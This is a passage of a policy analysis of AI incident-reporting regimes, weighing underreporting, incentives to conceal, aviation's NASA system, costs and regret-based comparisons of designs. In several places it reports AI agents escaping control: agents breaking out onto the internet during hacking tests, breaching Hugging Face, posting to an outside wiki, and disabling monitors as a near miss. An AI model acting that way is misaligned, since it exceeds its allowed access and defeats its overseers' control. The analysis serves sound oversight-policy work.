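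Rules can be revised quickly when the change doesn't need a legislature. NIST's staff proposed a category based on harm in May 2026, and by October the three agencies had published one that didn't require harm. MeriTalk's *NIST Outlines AI Incident-Response Road Map* describes plans for further changes, including separate guidance on attacks against AI and on misuse or malfunction. Binding law changes more slowly, and nobody is yet required to follow the October definition. Even a yearly update might be too slow in the fast scenario. New kinds of failure would be reported under the open category between updates, and those reports would be useful only if someone read them within days.

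## Why do incidents go unreported, and what does reporting cost?

Incidents may go unreported because people didn't notice them, didn't realise they should report them, or decided to hide them. Fines mainly deter hiding, and they can discourage companies from looking for incidents.

The AI incidents of 2026 include clear examples of the first two causes. Anthropic had the false police tip in its records for 72 days before anyone there noticed it. OpenAI's staff saw agents reaching the internet in May but did not recognise what it meant. Deliberate silence is harder to document, because outsiders learn of it only when the concealment fails. In one of the few proven cases, Cruise's first reports omitted that its car had dragged a pedestrian.

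### How much goes unreported?

There is no good estimate of how many AI incidents go unreported. Researchers would need a second, more complete count of incidents to compare with the reports. Medicine has such counts because hospitals keep records on every patient.

In *Under-Reporting of Adverse Drug Reactions* (2006), Lorna Hazell and Saad Shakir reviewed 37 studies that compared official reports of harmful drug reactions with the results of a more thorough search, for instance through medical records. In the median study, 94% of reactions went unreported. Among studies of serious reactions to particular drugs, the median was still 85%.

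The inspector general of the US health department also tried to find out why hospital staff don't report harm. Doctors reviewed the records of 780 Medicare patients who had left hospital in October 2008, looking for events in which care had harmed them. Investigators then asked the hospitals for any incident reports about those events. *Hospital Incident Reporting Systems Do Not Capture Most Patient Harm* (2012) estimated that staff had reported only 14% of them. According to the hospitals' administrators, staff had not considered another 62% reportable. Staff usually reported events like the remaining 25% or so, but had not reported these.

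If AI companies resemble hospitals, teaching staff what to report could help more than threatening them. But the administrators were explaining their own hospitals' failures, and they may have blamed misunderstanding because it is less embarrassing to admit than a cover-up.

In July 2022 the FBI secretly gained access to the network of Hive, a ransomware gang, and watched it for about seven months. This gave it a nearly complete list of Hive's victims, which is rare in cybersecurity. FBI director Christopher Wray said afterwards that only about 20% of Hive's victims had reported to law enforcement. Other gangs' victims may behave differently.

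Reporting rates can be much higher. Wei and Heim cite an estimate that the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) receives reports of 91% of collisions between wildlife and commercial aircraft. These collisions are hard to miss, and pilots have little reason to hide them because nobody is at fault. The FAA also receives reports from several sources. Air traffic staff supplied 7% of the reports in its database and added details to another 7%.

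Officials could estimate the rate for AI by comparing two lists. Suppose developers report 40 incidents to a regulator, outside researchers find 20, and five incidents are on both lists. The developers reported five of the researchers' 20, or 25%. If those 20 are typical, the 40 reports are also 25% of the total, which must be about

40 × 20 / 5 = 160.

The true total would probably be higher, because conspicuous incidents are more likely to appear on both lists. California could try this once it has enough cases, since its disaster agency takes reports from both developers and the public.

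### When does hiding an incident pay?

Suppose a company loses C by reporting an incident, through bad publicity, lost customers and the cost of dealing with officials. If it hides the incident and nobody finds out, it loses nothing. If someone exposes it, the company loses C anyway, plus a fine P and extra damage X, because people now know that it hid something. Reporting costs less than hiding if the chance of exposure is greater than

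C / (C + P + X).

If C is $20 million and the only additional loss, X, is California's maximum fine of $1 million, reporting pays only if the chance of exposure exceeds 20/21, or about 95%. If the company would also lose $79 million because customers and officials no longer trusted it, the threshold falls to 20/100, or 20%. These values of C and X are illustrative, and nobody knows the real ones for AI companies.

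Companies have the most reason to hide their worst incidents. If C were $200 million and a company would still lose an extra $80 million if caught hiding the incident, reporting would save it money only if the chance of exposure exceeded 71%. Serious incidents are often harder to conceal, which may offset this incentive.

Stock market evidence suggests that companies do make this kind of calculation. *Do Firms Underreport Information on Cyber-Attacks?* (Amir, Levi and Livne, 2018) compared cyberattacks that companies disclosed with attacks they withheld but outsiders later revealed. Share prices fell by about 0.7% after disclosed attacks and 3.6% after withheld ones. The paper concludes that managers tend to withhold the more severe attacks, and that they disclose an attack when investors already think there is about a 40% chance that one has happened.

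For a company worth $10 billion, the difference between those two falls is $290 million, far more than California's fine. Only some of that difference is a penalty for hiding attacks, though, because the withheld ones were probably worse to begin with.

The model leaves out a good deal. Executives don't know the chance of exposure and may underestimate it. A manager might hide an incident to protect a bonus even when the company would do better to report it. But many people report because the law requires it or they think it is right, and a company that reports may get useful help. The model also leaves out the harm to everyone else when a lesson stays secret, and preventing that harm is the main reason to have a reporting law.

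### Making silence less attractive

Governments can make reporting cheaper, hiding more expensive, or exposure more likely. Confidentiality makes reporting cheaper. Suppose a company that reports an incident in confidence loses $5 million if the incident stays out of the news, and the usual $20 million if it becomes public anyway. Hiding the incident then saves $5 million if nobody finds out and costs an additional P + X if someone does. The earlier formula still applies, with $5 million in place of C.

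| Cost of reporting | Fine | Extra damage if caught | Reporting pays if the chance of exposure exceeds |
|---|---|---|---|
| $20 million | $1 million | None | 95% |
| $5 million | $1 million | None | 83% |
| $20 million | $20 million | None | 50% |
| $5 million | $20 million | None | 20% |
| $5 million | $1 million | $79 million | 6% |

Confidentiality by itself has little effect on reporting when the fine is small. Confidentiality and a $20 million fine together have the same effect as $79 million of lost trust would have without confidentiality.

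Much larger fines are possible. The EU's maximum, $600 million for a company with a turnover of $20 billion, would lower the threshold in the first row to about 3%. But a fine matters only if officials can prove that the company broke a clear duty. Large fines can also discourage companies from disclosing old incidents, because reporting something that should have been reported a year ago may mean admitting to an offence.

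A safe harbour can solve that problem if it covers incidents that a company discovers late. The Cyber Incident Reporting for Critical Infrastructure Act (CIRCIA), a 2022 US law, offers a model. *CISA Town Halls Signal Key Cyber Rule Changes Ahead* (Fein, Skeath and Leslie, 2026) lists its protections. The public can't obtain reports through freedom-of-information requests, regulators can't base enforcement on their contents, and companies don't lose legal privilege by submitting them. Anyone who knowingly lies in a report can still face criminal charges.

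CIRCIA protects the report, but a company can still be held liable for the incident. For example, someone whose medical records leaked could sue the hospital using evidence other than the report. A safe harbour that removed that liability would be far more attractive to companies, but it would let a reckless company hurt someone and escape it by reporting the incident.

Whistleblower protection makes exposure more likely. Suppose 30 employees know about a hidden incident and each has a 1% chance of telling the authorities. The chance that at least one does so is

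1 − 0.99^30 ≈ 26%.

If better protection raised each employee's chance of reporting to 3%, the chance that at least one reports would be about 60%. This assumes that employees decide independently, but they may have the same manager and own company stock, and each may be waiting for someone else to speak first.

SB 53's whistleblower protections cover employees whose job is to assess, manage or address the risk of critical safety incidents. Large developers must also give these employees an internal channel for raising concerns anonymously. Winshell (2025), in *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections*, criticises late amendments that narrowed eligibility and weakened safeguards. Contractors do not qualify, and an engineer working on an unrelated product who sees an agent escape may not either.

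"Illusion" is a little strong, because California's general whistleblower law protects any employee who reports a suspected violation of law. That probably includes an engineer who reveals that the company failed to file a required report. But SB 53 requires companies to report so few events that they can often legally stay silent about a worrying one, and the general law may not protect an employee who reveals it. The EU's whistleblower directive, which applies to breaches of the AI Act, also covers contractors and former staff.

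Outside detection can also reveal incidents that the company has not noticed. Outside researchers found the OpenAI agents' messages on the German wiki, and Hugging Face detected the break-in before OpenAI knew that its agents were responsible. Secrecy may also protect attackers. Ben Colman, who runs the deepfake-detection company Reality Defender, told Bloomberg Government (*Tracking Corporate AI Threats Via Federal Database Gains Support*, 2025) that when companies hide security breaches, only the attackers know about them.

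### NASA's Aviation Safety Reporting System

On 1 December 1974, the crew of TWA Flight 514 misunderstood an instruction from air traffic control, descended too early on the approach to Dulles Airport near Washington, and hit a mountain, killing everyone on board. Six weeks earlier, a United Airlines crew had made the same mistake in the same place and narrowly missed the mountain. United warned its own pilots, but according to NASA's *50 Years of Turning Safety Reports Into Safer Skies* (2026), airlines had no system for sharing such details with each other.

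The FAA opened its own reporting programme in 1975. Linda Connell, who later directed NASA's reporting system, said the FAA programme received no reports in six months, according to AOPA, an association of American aircraft owners and pilots. She said the airline pilots' union told the FAA that someone else would have to receive the reports. James Dow, the FAA's deputy administrator, insisted on strong immunity, and the FAA asked NASA to run the system. NASA agreed partly because it wanted data on human error for its own research, as NASA's *Acquisition and Use of Incident Data* explains.

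The system opened in April 1976. NASA's *ASRS Program Briefing* sets out the immunity terms. The FAA may still find that a pilot broke a rule, but it will not impose a fine or suspend the pilot's licence if

- the violation was inadvertent,
- it did not involve a crime, an accident or a lack of competence,
- the FAA has not found the pilot in violation in the previous five years, and
- the pilot sent NASA a report within ten days of the violation, or of when they became aware of it or should have.

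Two analysts screen each report within five working days, and they may phone the reporter for details. NASA then removes everything that identifies the reporter, returns the strip of the form with their name on it, and destroys the original. If the FAA later accuses the pilot, they can use the strip to prove that they reported in time. Connell told NBAA (2012), a business aviation group, that NASA had never breached a reporter's confidentiality in a million reports over 36 years.

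Pilots and others sent NASA about 400 reports a month at first and now usually send more than 10,000. The total has passed 2.3 million, and NASA has used the reports to issue more than 8,150 alerts. After one alert in 2023, Los Angeles airport agreed to repaint, enlarge and move an "X" on the pavement so that pilots wouldn't mistake a closed area for an active one. NASA can't order such changes, so it depends on airports, manufacturers and the FAA to make them.

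The reports also contributed to the "sterile cockpit" rule of 1981, which bans non-essential conversation and tasks during critical parts of a flight. Connell credits the rule to the reports, but a 1974 crash in North Carolina had already drawn attention to pilots chatting during an approach. Flying has become much safer since 1976, for many reasons, and NASA acknowledges that nobody can know how many accidents the system prevented.

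### Would it work for a few rival AI companies?

Pilots can stay anonymous because there are so many of them. In a presentation based on 2008 figures, NASA estimated that about 850,000 people could use its reporting system. Only a handful of companies develop the most capable AI models. If a report said that hundreds of agents had broken into another company during a hacking test, readers could probably guess the developer even with the name removed.

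The FAA could also remove much of what pilots feared, because it was the agency that would have punished them. An AI company may worry more about customers, investors, lawsuits and competitors, and no regulator can grant it immunity from those. A detailed report could give a rival clues about what a new model can do or how the company trained it.

The immunity terms would also fit AI companies badly. They exclude accidents and crimes, so a similar rule might not cover the Hugging Face breach and would be most useful for near misses. The five-year condition makes sense for an individual pilot, who should rarely break a rule. A developer running millions of agents might have its first violation within weeks and then lose immunity for five years.

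Pilots also know that the FAA may learn of a mistake even if they don't report it. Controllers see aircraft on radar, and a crew member or another pilot may report it. In the withholding model's terms, a mistake is likely to be exposed, and pilots lose little by reporting it. When an AI agent misbehaves inside a developer's own network, there may be no one like the controller to see it.

The aviation model looks more promising for people who use AI at work. There are many thousands of hospitals, banks and schools, so a nurse could report that a diagnostic tool had missed a tumour without revealing where she worked. NASA already runs a similar system for railways. The model might also help with employees of AI developers, although a report that hid an employee's name could still identify the company.

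### What does reporting cost?

The best official estimates of the cost of reporting come from the proposed rule to implement CIRCIA. The rule would require organisations in 16 sectors, such as energy, health care and finance, to report substantial cyber incidents within 72 hours and ransom payments within 24. CISA (2024), the US cybersecurity agency, put the total cost at $2.6 billion over 11 years, of which industry would pay $1.4 billion and the government $1.2 billion. The rule would cover 316,244 organisations, which would send about 210,000 reports (range 84,000 to 464,000).

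| Cost to industry | Estimate |
|---|---|
| Covered organisations learn the rule | $502 million |
| Other businesses find out that it doesn't cover them | $432 million |
| Covered organisations refresh their knowledge each year | $122 million |
| Storing data and records after incidents | $306 million |
| Writing and sending reports | $79 million |
| Help-desk calls and enforcement | $4 million |

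Writing the reports accounts for only about 5% of industry's cost, or roughly $375 per report. CISA assumed three hours for a first report and seven and a half for an update. The almost 13 million businesses outside the rule would together spend more than five times as much confirming that it doesn't apply to them as covered businesses would spend writing reports. An AI law could therefore save more money by making its scope obvious than by shortening the reporting form.

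These figures don't include the cost of investigating an incident, which a company might have to do anyway. Three hours also seems low for a serious incident, because lawyers and executives would want to check every sentence.

CISA described the benefits of its reporting rule but did not put a dollar value on them. The rule's annualised cost is about $245 million. If a typical serious incident costs $10 million (an invented figure), the rule would have to prevent about 25 incidents a year to pay for itself, or one in every 630 of the roughly 15,800 reportable incidents CISA expects annually.

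CISA's cyber incident reporting rule is still not in force. Congress passed the law requiring it in March 2022, and CISA published its proposal in April 2024. CISA sent the final version to the White House for review on 1 October 2026, after missing a September target. MeriTalk's *CISA Updates Cyber Incident Reporting Form* (2026) says the review was still pending on 11 November. National Law Review's *CIRCIA Final Rule Nears Completion* (2026) gives early 2027 as the expected effective date, almost five years after the law passed. If AI becomes transformative quickly, an AI reporting rule delayed that long could come too late.

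### Duplicate reports, leaks and lawsuits

Part of the delay came from industry's complaints about duplication. CIRCIA lets an organisation skip reporting to CISA if it has already given another federal agency much the same information within a similar timeframe. But Fein and colleagues point out that CISA's proposal didn't identify any existing requirement that would qualify. At public meetings in June 2026, speakers asked CISA to align the rule with health-privacy and stock-market rules, and CISA promised only to coordinate with other agencies.

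AI companies may have the same problem. From January 2027, a developer whose agent exposed people's private data might have to report to California, New York and the EU's AI Office under AI laws, and separately to data-protection authorities. Each would define a reportable incident differently and set its own deadline and form. The engineers who know what happened would have to help with every report in the same few days they were trying to contain the agent.

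Collecting reports in one place also creates a target for hackers. Speakers at the June meetings worried about a government database of companies' network designs, defences and unrepaired weaknesses. The fear is reasonable, because in January 2024 hackers broke into the online tool through which chemical plants sent CISA their security assessments. CISA found no evidence that the hackers took data but warned the plants that the hackers might have seen their assessments. A database of AI incidents could contain detailed instructions for defeating a developer's safeguards, so stealing it could do more harm than many of the incidents in it.

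Companies also worry about lawsuits. Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a think tank that favours light regulation, told Bloomberg Government that reporting could lead to lawsuits. Caroline Jeanmarie of the Future Society, a nonprofit that wants a national AI incident database, replied that reporting would reduce the risk, because a company could use its participation to show that it had acted responsibly.

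Both could be right about different companies. A report would help a developer's defence if the developer fixed the fault within a week, but would prove that the developer knew about the fault if it was left in place for a year. That would give companies a good reason to fix what they report, but also a reason not to report faults they can't fix quickly. Keeping reports out of court, as CIRCIA does, removes that reason not to report, but also weakens the incentive to fix what they report.

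### Too many reports

Broad reporting criteria can produce so many reports that officials miss the important ones. NASA received 8,846 reports in February 2026 and issued 36 alerts, or about four for every 1,000 reports. This ratio suggests roughly how rare urgent reports might be, though one alert can draw on several reports.

Suppose an AI office with a broad trigger receives 10,000 reports a year, and 40 of them are grave. Its staff quickly screen every report, flagging 90% of the grave ones and, by mistake, 5% of the others. The office can investigate 100 cases a year and can't tell which flagged reports are grave. A narrower trigger would bring in only 1,000 reports but would miss 10 of the 40 grave cases.

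| | Reports | Flagged | Grave cases investigated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Broad trigger, 5% of minor reports flagged by mistake | 10,000 | 534 | About 7 of 40 |
| Narrow trigger, same screening | 1,000 | 76 | 27 of 40 |
| Broad trigger, 0.5% of minor reports flagged by mistake | 10,000 | 86 | 36 of 40 |

With ordinary screening, the narrow trigger finds four times as many grave cases as the broad one, even though it excludes a quarter of them from the start. The broad trigger does better if screening is very accurate. It also keeps the reports that screening missed on file, so an investigator could return to them after a similar incident.

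CISA considered this objection but was more worried about receiving too few reports than too many, because it thought technology could help it manage large volumes. The table supports that view only if the technology is accurate. CISA has started to make screening easier with a new voluntary form that records attackers' methods in standard terms, so that analysts can match related incidents. The terms for AI incidents are less settled, and when METR and Redwood used AI agents to read OpenAI's records, they found the agents often unreliable.

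Screening also needs staff. SecurityWeek reported that CISA asked for $116 million for the programme in fiscal 2025, when it expected about 25,000 reports a year. That is roughly $4,600 per report. At the same rate, an AI office that received 10,000 reports a year would need $46 million. It might need more per report, because people who can investigate advanced AI systems are scarce and AI companies pay them very well.

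### Large developers and small deployers

A reporting duty costs far more in total if it covers small businesses that use AI than if it covers only large AI developers. CISA estimated that someone at each covered organisation would spend 13 hours learning the cyber rule, at a cost of $1,587. At that rate, a similar AI rule would cost ten large developers about $16,000 in total and a million small businesses about $1.6 billion, before anyone reported anything. A rule could easily cover many small businesses by accident. CRN's *CISA* reports that 310,855 of the organisations under the cyber rule, or 98%, count as small.

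Small deployers also tend to have less information to report. A clinic may know that its software gave a patient the wrong dose, but it usually doesn't have the model's logs or know which version was running. It can describe the harm in a few minutes, but a form that asked for the technical cause would take hours and produce guesses. Still, leaving clinics out entirely would lose information that developers don't have. Voluntary reporting can also miss incidents, as Dixon and Frase found for health care in their CSET paper on hybrid reporting.

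For a large developer, the expensive part is finding incidents. Anthropic searched 481 million records for past misbehaviour. Even a permanent team of 20 people to do this work, at $400,000 each, would cost $8 million a year, or 0.04% of a company's $20 billion revenue. A report that led officials to delay a product would cost much more. If the product earned $50 million a week, a one-week delay would cost as much as the team does in six years. The delay might well be worth it to the public, but the company's executives would anticipate that cost when deciding whether to report.

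Some large developers may nevertheless gain from a reporting duty that applies to all of them. Sean McGregor, who launched the AI Incident Database, told Bloomberg Government that without good official statistics, people will blame the most responsible company in an industry for harm done by the least responsible one. A careful developer that reports voluntarily can look worse than a careless rival that reports nothing. If both must report, and officials can check that they do, customers are more likely to be able to tell which one is careful.

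## Which reporting design does best across the scenarios?

A government has four broad options for AI incident reporting:

- A, none: it relies on journalists, lawsuits and existing regulators.
- B, voluntary: anyone may report to a confidential office, but nobody has to.
- C, harm-only: companies must report an incident once an AI system has caused serious harm.
- D, broad: companies must report serious harm, control incidents and grave near misses. Everyone else can use a protected voluntary channel, and independent investigators examine the worst cases.

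The table gives an invented net benefit for each design in each scenario. The last column shows each design's largest shortfall in any scenario, compared with the best of the four designs in that scenario.

| Design | Normal | Gradual | Fast | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, none | 0 | 0 | 0 | 9 |
| B, voluntary | 2 | 3 | 1 | 6 |
| C, harm-only | 4 | 3 | 1 | 6 |
| D, broad | 3 | 9 | 3 | 1 |

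For example, harm-only reporting yields 3 in the gradual scenario and the broad design yields 9, so harm-only reporting has a regret of 6 there. On these numbers, the broad design is easily the best overall, because it is the best of the four in both transformative scenarios and only 1 behind harm-only reporting in the normal one.

If AI stays normal, failures recur and mostly do limited damage, so a government can learn nearly everything it needs from the harm they cause. The broad design adds many reports, and writing and reading them probably takes more effort than the extra lessons are worth. In the gradual scenario, those reports could reveal a dangerous fault years before a catastrophe. In the fast scenario, most of them would arrive too late, so the broad design yields only 3. It would not protect people well there, but its regret is zero because the other three designs do even worse.

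### Could anyone act on the warnings?

The broad design leads because of its early warnings, which help only if someone can act on them. If officials had no power to restrict a model, or too few staff to read the reports, the design would still do as well in the normal scenario, because companies would learn from reports of harm. In the gradual scenario, the resources spent on early warnings would prevent nothing. In the fast scenario, engineers would spend critical days writing reports, and the public might wrongly assume that the government had the situation under control. The other designs depend much less on early warnings, so their values stay the same.

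| Design | Normal | Gradual | Fast | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, none | 0 | 0 | 0 | 4 |
| B, voluntary | 2 | 3 | 1 | 2 |
| C, harm-only | 4 | 3 | 1 | 0 |
| D, broad | 3 | 2 | −1 | 2 |

Adopting harm-only reporting now does at least as well as every other design in all three scenarios. Even someone certain that AI will transform society within two years should prefer it to the broad design.

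In the first table, a forecast changes which design is best only for someone who is very sure that AI will stay normal. With an 80% chance of the normal scenario and 10% for each of the others, harm-only and broad reporting have the same expected benefit, 3.6. If the chance of the normal scenario is lower and the rest is split evenly, broad reporting has the higher expected benefit. The choice therefore depends more on whether the government can respond to a warning than on what AI becomes.

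The government doesn't have to respond perfectly. Let q be the share of the warnings' value that it manages to use. The first table assumes q = 1 and the second assumes q = 0. The broad design yields 2 + 7q in the gradual scenario and −1 + 4q in the fast one. Its largest regret is smaller than harm-only reporting's once q exceeds 2/7, or about 29%. The exact figure means little because all these values are invented, but the example shows that a government could waste most of the warnings' value and still have good reason to collect them.

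The US government can act quickly. In June 2026 it forced Anthropic to suspend its most advanced models for nearly three weeks, according to CNA's *Anthropic quietly pitches its own AI safety Bill to US lawmakers*. A routine incident report might not get the same response.

Anthropic's draft bill, which Politico reported in October, would let the Commerce Department ask a federal judge to halt a model. The danger would have to be foreseeable, imminent, and capable of causing over 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage. It would also have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack, or the model evading its developer's controls. No other federal agency could suspend a model. Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI, a think tank, called the draft "pretty reasonable" but weaker than the FRONTIER Act, a competing House bill.

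A power like this suits an emergency, but it probably wouldn't have helped when OpenAI's agents first reached the internet in May, because few judges would have seen that as an imminent catastrophe. To act on such early warnings, officials would also need milder powers, such as ordering a developer to hand over its logs or add a safeguard.

### What do reformers propose?

In their CSET paper, Dixon and Frase recommend combining mandatory, voluntary and citizen reporting, because each misses incidents that the others could catch. Mandatory reporting prevents gaps between sectors. Voluntary reporting covers organisations outside the mandate, and Dixon and Frase think it might also soften opposition to the mandatory part. Citizen reporting would give members of the public an easy way to report incidents themselves. Dixon and Frase also suggest that AI systems carry something like a flight recorder,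 to save technical data and details of the system's surroundings when something goes wrong.

Dixon and Frase leave the definition of which incidents companies must report to later work. Their hybrid could therefore end up close to either the harm-only or the broad design, since those two differ mostly in that definition.

The proposal closest to the broad design is *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes*, a September 2026 brief by Zaheed Kara, published by GovAI, an AI governance research organisation. Kara argues that current rules don't reliably ensure that companies report incidents, that outsiders investigate them, or that other developers learn from them. The table lists his seven recommendations, each with a 2026 example of the kind of problem it could address.

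| Recommendation | Example from 2026 |
|---|---|
| Require reports of near misses | OpenAI's agents reached the internet in May, and probably no rule made this reportable |
| Cover training, evaluation and internal use | The main model in the Hugging Face breach was an unreleased prototype |
| Require independent investigation of serious cases | OpenAI decided which weeks METR could examine |
| Make it easier to trace agents to their source | Hugging Face announced the breach without knowing whose agents were responsible |
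| Specify what data developers must keep | Anthropic needed records from 72 days earlier to find the false police tip |
| Pilot safe harbours for early, candid reports | OpenAI sent the EU no formal report about RubyGems |
| Require plans to fix failures, check that developers carry them out, and share the lessons | OpenAI restarted its hacking tests after an outage, and agents were back on the internet the next day |

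The last recommendation may be the most valuable, because English hospitals kept misplacing feeding tubes for years after the health service had learned how to prevent it. GovAI points out that the EU's rules don't require independent investigations or regular sharing of lessons between developers.

The voluntary hub that Croxton and colleagues proposed for the Federation of American Scientists is an example of design B. They would put it at NIST, which works closely with companies but doesn't regulate them, and estimate its cost at $10 million to $25 million a year. The form would require very little information. The proposal also includes a clever incentive for companies to share their failures. Those that let the hub share a redacted version of their report could get earlier or fuller access to other companies' reports.

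Copying aviation's confidential reporting scheme might not be enough for AI. Wei and Heim recount that the Federal Railroad Administration copied it and had NASA run the new scheme, but only 23 of some 800 American railway companies took part. Some of those left because they thought it was ineffective. AI companies have even less reason to join, because they compete intensely and have almost no labour unions, which help to run some of aviation's other voluntary schemes.

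Some direct evidence also favours mandatory reporting. Wei and Heim cite a study of laws that made companies report cybersecurity incidents to state attorneys general. Consumer complaints about identity theft fell by 10.1% on average, possibly because the laws deterred unsafe practices. If so, a reporting duty can reduce harm even when nobody learns much from the reports.

The Reason Foundation, a libertarian think tank, would keep the reporting duty narrow. Its article *California's AI law works by staying narrow*, written soon after California passed SB 53 in 2025, praises the law for basing its rules on demonstrated risks instead of hypothetical ones. The foundation argues that disclosure leaves companies free to experiment and gives lawmakers the information to write better rules later. It also worries that reporting could become a formality. Large developers must send California quarterly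 summaries of their risk assessments even when nothing has changed, and officials could miss the few that matter.

That worry is reasonable, and it is stronger for a broader reporting duty. But the article also accepts that the law's value depends on the information it produces. By that standard, SB 53 has started badly, because it produced no report of the Hugging Face breach.

### The Institute for Progress's low-regret test

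In July 2026, more than 1,300 employees of leading AI companies asked the US government to help develop the means to "pace" automated AI development. The Institute for Progress, a think tank, responded with 23 recommendations that it calls low-regret. Fist, Khan and colleagues (2026), in *How Should the US Prepare for Increasingly Automated AI R&D?*, chose policies that meet five criteria:

1. They target only AI development that could lead to serious and irreversible harm.
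2. They slow the spread of existing AI as little as possible.
3. They cost little, or bring clear benefits, even if AI never automates its own research.
4. They don't systematically disadvantage more cautious companies and countries.
5. They don't create a regulator that someone is likely to misuse.

This checklist doesn't calculate regret, but it is useful for comparing designs. Purely voluntary reporting does badly on the fourth criterion, because the most candid company attracts the most criticism. Requiring every clinic and shop that uses AI to report would do badly on the second. A broad reporting duty on a few large developers looks reasonable on all five, provided officials can't use the reports to favour one company over another.

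The first criterion excludes the wrongful arrest in Atlanta, which resulted from police using an existing system. The checklist therefore supports only the part of a reporting system that deals with developers. A government that also wanted reports of faulty hospital software would have to justify collecting them separately.

Only one of the 23 recommendations deals directly with incident reports. It asks Congress to legislate on incident reporting, whistleblower protection and related matters. Fist and colleagues point to several bills that would do much of this, including Moran's and the FRONTIER Act. The FRONTIER Act, introduced in July 2026, would require developers to report critical safety incidents within 72 hours and to say whether an incident involved internal use of a model. Fist and colleagues note that neither California's law nor New York's would have required OpenAI to disclose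 its agents' break-in. A federal law could have the same gap if Congress defined "critical safety incident" as California does.

The recommendations also cover the ability to respond. They would give the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, the part of NIST that evaluates advanced AI, at least $84 million a year and let it place staff inside AI companies. This would raise q in the regret tables. A government that adopted the reporting recommendation without the funding would risk the situation shown in the second table.

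People who want AI to spread quickly have a political reason to support these measures. Fist and colleagues fear that if AI caused serious harm that no one had prepared for, public anger could lead to crude restrictions such as a ban on new data centres. Dixon and Frase make a similar point about nuclear power. Germany's parliament voted to phase it out shortly after the Fukushima disaster in 2011, and the country's last plants closed in 2023.

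### What did the two camps agree on?

The joint essay in Asterisk by the *AI 2027* and *AI as Normal Technology* camps endorses "transparency, auditing, and reporting", but the details under that heading aren't mainly about incidents. The two camps want independent auditors to test systems during and after training, stronger protection for whistleblowers, and safe harbours for outside researchers. The reports they mention there are developers' explanations of why they believe their systems are safe.

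The essay brings up incidents later, when it discusses the danger of a company rapidly improving its AI in secret. Both camps say that information about safety incidents should reach the public quickly in that situation. They also agree that governments need more technical expertise. Supporters of the harm-only and broad designs could both accept these points, so it would be a stretch to say that the camps have jointly endorsed mandatory reporting of near misses.

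They disagree more about what reporting can achieve. Narayanan and Kapoor treat AI that defies its makers as a speculative risk. *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology*, a reply from AI Futures Project, the nonprofit behind *AI 2027*, rejects putting some risks in a "speculative" category and giving them lower priority. It also says governments shouldn't wait until a risk is more immediate to prepare for it.

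By July 2026 the AI Futures Project wanted much more than reporting. According to Axios' *First look* (2026), the group proposed delaying superintelligence until 2040 by slowing research, forcing AI companies to be more transparent, and spreading power across more companies and countries.

Adding a long delay to the options changes the regret calculation, because a policy's regret depends on the alternatives it is compared with. Suppose the delay is worth −20 in the normal scenario, 20 in the gradual one and 60 in the fast one. Its largest regret is 24, because it gives up 20 units of progress in the normal scenario, where harm-only reporting would have gained 4. The broad design's largest regret rises from 1 to 57. It is still the best of the four reporting designs, but it is no longer a low-regret choice.

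Reporting is compatible with delay, though. A government that wanted to slow AI research would need to know what companies were doing, and one that refused would have even more use for warnings. The AI Futures Project can therefore support the broad design and still think it does far too little.

### Whose systems should the duty cover?

California and New York decide which developers to cover mainly by how much computing power a developer uses to train a model. In *Incident Reporting Beyond Frontier Models*, Matias and Zhang (2026) argue that this is the wrong test for AI agents, because the same model is much riskier when it can browse the web and control a computer than when it only answers questions. They would base coverage on how autonomous a system is, what tools it has and where people use it.

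Open models strengthen Matias and Zhang's case. In June 2026, researchers at the University of Toronto showed that publicly available models running on local machines could power a computer worm that adapts as it spreads. The models' original developers would have no logs of such an attack. Matias and Zhang therefore want reporting to cover the whole supply chain, including the companies that adapt and deploy a model.

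The Reason Foundation supports the computing threshold but expects it to become outdated. It notes that the efficiency of AI training has often doubled every 16 months. At that rate, a model that takes 10^26 operations to train today would take one eighth as many in four years, well below the threshold. The largest developers will probably keep using more computing power, so the law would still cover their newest models, but it would miss smaller companies that had reached today's level.

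One big advantage of computing power is that a developer can calculate it before training begins. Autonomy is harder to measure and can change after release, since a customer can connect a chatbot to a payment system in an afternoon. A law based on autonomy could also cover many small businesses, which would spend far more on learning the rules than on writing reports.

Who should have to report depends partly on the scenario. In the fast scenario, the most serious incidents would probably start inside the largest developers, which a computing threshold already covers. In the normal scenario, hospitals, employers and police forces would see most of the harm first. Governments could cover both scenarios by placing the full reporting duty on large developers and asking deployers to send their usual regulator a short notice when an AI system causes serious harm.

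Revenue tests can also miss companies that spend heavily on research before they sell anything. Anthropic's framework for its draft bill avoids this gap by covering developers of very large models if they have either annual AI revenue above $500 million or an annual AI research budget above $1 billion, according to a law firm's summary, Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026).

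### Which events should companies have to report?

Most reformers would make companies report deaths and serious damage, but they disagree about near misses. Caroline Jeanmarie of the Future Society told Bloomberg Government that reporting should be mandatory for deaths, disruption of critical infrastructure, and chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear threats. She would keep near-miss reporting voluntary, whereas GovAI would make it mandatory for companies.

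Jeanmarie's approach is closer to normal practice. Wei and Heim found that near-miss schemes in other industries tend to be voluntary, and experts agree that people who report their own near misses shouldn't face punishment. But near misses in those industries usually have other witnesses, whereas a developer may be the only one who could report a near miss inside its own network.

A law that requires companies to report near misses could fine them for hiding one without penalizing them for the near miss itself. This would preserve most of what makes voluntary schemes attractive, although companies might still fear what officials would do with the information.

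The two camps should find it easier to agree on control incidents than on AI catastrophe. A future AI takeover may be speculative, but an agent breaking into another company's servers is a demonstrated event. Sceptics have their own reason to want such events reported, because years of minor incidents that never got worse would support their view.

"Grave near miss" would need a careful definition, because companies could easily exploit the phrase. Wei and Heim describe how car manufacturers exploited vagueness in federal requirements that they hand over documents about safety defects. Some denied that a defect existed or gave confusing answers, and one later recalled its cars for the fault the regulator had identified. A law could list factual conditions, such as an agent reaching the internet without permission or disabling a monitor, and keep an open category for other grave near misses.

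### Who should receive the reports?

Proposals and laws name very different offices, from NIST to California's disaster agency and New York's financial regulator.

Wei and Heim found that regulators usually run mandatory systems because they can enforce the duty to report, while other agencies tend to run voluntary ones because people trust those agencies more. Regulators may avoid asking for reports if many incidents would make them look bad. This suggests that the broad design needs at least a regulator to take the mandatory reports, with the power to act on them, and a separate body to take the voluntary ones.

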